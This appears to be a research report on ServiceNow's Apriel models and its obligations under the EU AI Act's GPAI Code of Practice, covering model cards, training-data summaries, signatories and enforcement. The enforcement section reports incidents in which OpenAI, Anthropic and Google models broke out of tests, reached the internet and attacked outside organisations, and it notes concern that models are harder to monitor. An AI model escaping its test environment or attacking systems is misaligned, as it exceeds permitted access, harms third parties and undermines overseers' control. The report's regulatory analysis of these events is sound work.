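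One possible reason is that ServiceNow moved content moderation to other models. The May card lists the platform's content-monitoring layer among the model's uses, but the September card doesn't. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card*, that product now relies on a model from Virtue AI and on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But *Now Assist Guardian* (2026), a ServiceNow documentation page updated in March, still describes the product as built on ServiceNow's own small model. Even if moderation did move, Apriel 13B runs agents that can call other software, so its resistance to manipulation still matters.

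### Documents that have not turned up

No copyright policy, contact point for rightsholders or completed training-content template for any Apriel model has been found from ServiceNow. The Code lets a signatory keep its copyright policy internal, so ServiceNow may well have one. But information about the contact point and complaints procedure has to be easy to find, and the training summary has to be public, so not finding them matters more.

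To address infringing outputs, both cards refer customers to ServiceNow's *AI Acceptable Use Policy*. Under the Code, a policy of this kind should prohibit infringing uses. Neither card describes a technical safeguard against reproducing protected text.

ServiceNow doesn't appear to have replaced the September 2025 card. Its *Now LLM Service updates* (2026), last updated on 27 May, still lists version 2 as the newest card for its small language model. ServiceNow updated its card for other companies' models in 2026, but no card for Apriel 2.0 has been found.

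The open models have the weakest data documentation. The European Open Source AI Index found no datasheet (a document describing the training data) for Apriel-1.6 and judged its model card incomplete. It also found "no information" on pretraining data, which slightly overstates the gap for the wider Apriel family, because ServiceNow has said that Apriel-1.5 used pretraining text from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection. That collection includes Nemotron-CC, which is drawn from Common Crawl, so Apriel-1.5 may well have been trained on Common Crawl text. But ServiceNow's press release doesn't name the datasets, and a completed template would have to name the large ones.

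### How many providers have published a summary

At first, ServiceNow was one of many providers that hadn't published a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), of Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, looked for published summaries and devised a way to grade them in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. By 12 January 2026, they had found five documents through a wider search. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. The fifth was a Microsoft file for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary.

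They scored each document on up to 242 metrics, giving more weight to the more important questions, and combined the results into grades for transparency and usefulness. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. The method counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a middling grade doesn't show that a company broke the law.

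By 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the online archive that grew out of the study, had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. All six companies that the researchers first checked now had at least one. Many of the summaries are thin, and all the graded ones from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness. Meta has published three summaries although it did not sign the Code, but none has been found from ServiceNow, which did sign.

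The archive also lists 46 models, including Apriel-1.5, that on a preliminary analysis need a summary but don't seem to have one. Apriel-1.5's inclusion supports the view that ServiceNow is its provider, although the AI Accountability Lab doesn't publish a compute estimate with the list. Summaries are hard to find because companies put them in different places, so ServiceNow could have published one that the researchers missed.

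The same list includes three models that ServiceNow takes from other companies: gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for publishing the missing summaries for those models. The AI Office is investigating whether providers are meeting the summary requirement, according to a Euractiv report that the archive cites.

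## How ServiceNow compares with other signatories and with companies that refused

ServiceNow signed the same document as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but took on far fewer obligations, because the legal duties behind the safety chapter don't apply to its models. The signatories most like it are IBM, Cohere and Writer, which also sell AI to businesses. Signing hasn't spared companies from regulatory questions, since the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents at the end of 2026. No enforcement report found so far names ServiceNow, although it may fit the description of the companies that the Commission contacted about training data.

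### Who has signed

The Commission's first list, *Signatories of Code of Practice* (2025), had 26 names. It has changed since then:

| Date | Companies | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined and eight companies left |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

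The totals leave out xAI, which the European Commission lists separately because it signed only one chapter.

The eight companies that left are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a well-known model developer. The European Commission gives no reason on its page, but the names were gone by 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began. A small firm with no model of its own had little to gain from signing and may not have wanted the AI Office to start checking its adherence, though this is a guess based on the timing. The Commission may also have removed the names itself.

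All the large developers on the first list stayed on it, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The main developers missing are Meta, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models.

The list also matters to ServiceNow as a buyer of models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which supply models for its products, have all signed, as has Mistral, whose models it used to build most of the Apriel family. Signing commits them to the Code's documentation form and to answering questions from companies like ServiceNow within 14 days. NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models ServiceNow chose as the basis for Apriel 2.0, has made no such commitment. It may still owe ServiceNow documentation under Article 53, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

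### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI and Anthropic develop models with systemic risk, so all three chapters of the Code cover legal duties they already have. OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code's publication, that it intended to sign if the AI Board approved the text. Anthropic followed on 21 July and wrote that the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported. ServiceNow's announcement was mostly about what its customers could show their auditors.

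The three companies' obligations differ more than their statements do. OpenAI and Anthropic must carry out all ten commitments of the safety chapter, while ServiceNow mainly has to keep records and maintain a copyright policy.

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had also publicly set out how its work on safety, security and transparency lines up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). No similar account from ServiceNow has turned up. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported safety incidents to the Commission that summer before making them public, according to EU officials in a news report carried by Euronext.

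Google signed with open reluctance, warning in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. It was specifically worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. It also said it hoped the Code would give Europeans access to first-rate AI tools, and promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate.

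Two of Google's three worries could also apply to ServiceNow, which has training methods to protect and datasets of uncertain copyright status. But the Code poses much less risk to ServiceNow than to Google, because the weights of ServiceNow's open models are already public and the company says it runs no crawlers. ServiceNow also uses the announcement to market its governance software, so complaints about regulation would have been out of place there.

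### xAI and Meta

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a post on X on 31 July 2025, it said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by other means.

xAI's choice is almost the reverse of ServiceNow's position. The two chapters xAI rejected are the only ones that ServiceNow's signature is known to commit it to in practice. Both companies appear on the same Commission page, but their signatures have almost nothing in common.

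Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and contained measures that went well beyond the AI Act. It also said that the Code hindered innovation, as Kroet reported, and that Europe was taking the wrong course on AI.

The European Commission says the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. It also disputes the objection that the Code creates legal uncertainty, saying that providers who follow it gain certainty because the Commission has already accepted the Code as a way to show compliance.

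Meta's objection about extra measures is harder to dismiss. The Code binds only its signatories, so formally Meta avoids anything in it that goes beyond the Act. In practice, the European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code, which makes it a benchmark for them too. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes from the first information requests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. A company that considers a measure excessive can leave it out, but it should expect to explain why.

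Meta's position on the Code doesn't appear to have changed. Its name was still missing from the list in September 2026.

### Other business-software companies

IBM, Cohere and Writer are better comparisons for ServiceNow than the frontier laboratories. All three develop models aimed mainly at businesses: IBM (Granite), Cohere (Command) and Writer (Palmyra). They were still on the list of signatories in September 2026, with no note of a partial signature. The European Commission doesn't show whether any of them applies the safety chapter to particular models.

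The Code covers the core of Cohere's and Writer's businesses because their own language models are central to what they sell. ServiceNow sells workflow software in which Apriel is one model among many, and customers can choose a GPT, Gemini or Claude model for some tasks. ServiceNow's signature therefore doesn't give customers the same assurance as Cohere's, because much of the AI in ServiceNow's products comes from other companies that have signed the Code themselves.

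Salesforce, a ServiceNow rival that has trained its own language models, such as the xGen family, is not on the list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, but Salesforce may be absent because it has no model the rules cover. The list doesn't include reasons for a company's absence, so a buyer would have to ask Salesforce whether it refused.

### What signing changes in practice

The AI Office checks whether signatories follow the Code. The European Commission expects to need more detailed information from companies that have not signed it, including about changes to a model over its whole life. The AI Office may also ask these companies more often for access to their models so that it can run evaluations.

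The Commission promised companies "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden" when it invited them to sign. Companies that often update large models should benefit most. ServiceNow probably benefits little, because few of its models clearly fall under the rules and signing does not ease its main remaining duty, which is to publish a summary of training content.

ServiceNow gets some benefit from signing because most of its models are modified versions of other companies' models. The Commission expects to question non-signatories more closely about modifications, among other subjects.

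The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. If it produces a new text, ServiceNow and the other signatories would have to decide whether to sign it.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also use the Signatory Taskforce to influence how the AI Office interprets the Code. According to Werner, the taskforce may comment on guidance documents and gather views from outsiders, but its comments don't replace the AI Office's public consultations. It only has to meet once a year.

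The GPAI Signatory Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). Its second meeting, on 13 March, dealt with copyright. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the fourth, on 17 July, about two weeks before enforcement began.

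ServiceNow's membership in the taskforce is unconfirmed, because the AI Office lists the members in the taskforce's rulebook, the Vademecum, and no copy has been found. Most signatories joined, so ServiceNow is more likely than not a member. The copyright meetings would have been the most useful to it, since the Code offers little guidance on the ready-made datasets that ServiceNow appears to use.

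### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission has not named the recipients.

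Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives more detail from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
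- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen said the Commission did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. This suggests that cooperation reduces formal requests, as the Commission had promised signatories, but she did not say that the companies that weren't sent questions had signed the Code.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

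The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have led to closer questioning. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

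In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

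*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code may help the Commission because signatories of the safety chapter promise safety measures throughout a model's life, but a fine would have to be based on a breach of the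 Act.

The incidents also involved both signatories and non-signatories. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google, which signed, disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. Borak mentions a hacking incident involving a model from Meta, which didn't sign.

ServiceNow's products use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Commission restricted one of those models in the EU, ServiceNow might have to move its European customers to another.

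### Whether the Commission has contacted ServiceNow

The copyright questions in the August requests are more relevant to ServiceNow. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form on training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. No such form has been found for Apriel-1.5, and the AI Accountability Lab lists the model among those that seem to need one. If the AI Office also considers ServiceNow the model's provider, the company fits the first of these two groups.

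That is not evidence that ServiceNow received a request. Many other models seem to lack a summary too, and the AI Office may have started with better-known developers. It may also have concluded that ServiceNow's modifications are too small to make it a provider, or have found a summary that others missed. ServiceNow is not known to have publicly mentioned a request.

The AI Office has opened a tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler. A publisher that suspects its work is in Apriel's training data could file a complaint. ServiceNow could use the reporting channel if a supplier failed to provide documentation.

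The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as those about compute. The groups focus on the most advanced models, but the same problem applies to small ones. Training compute largely determines whether ServiceNow is the provider of Apriel-1.5, and ServiceNow has not published that figure.
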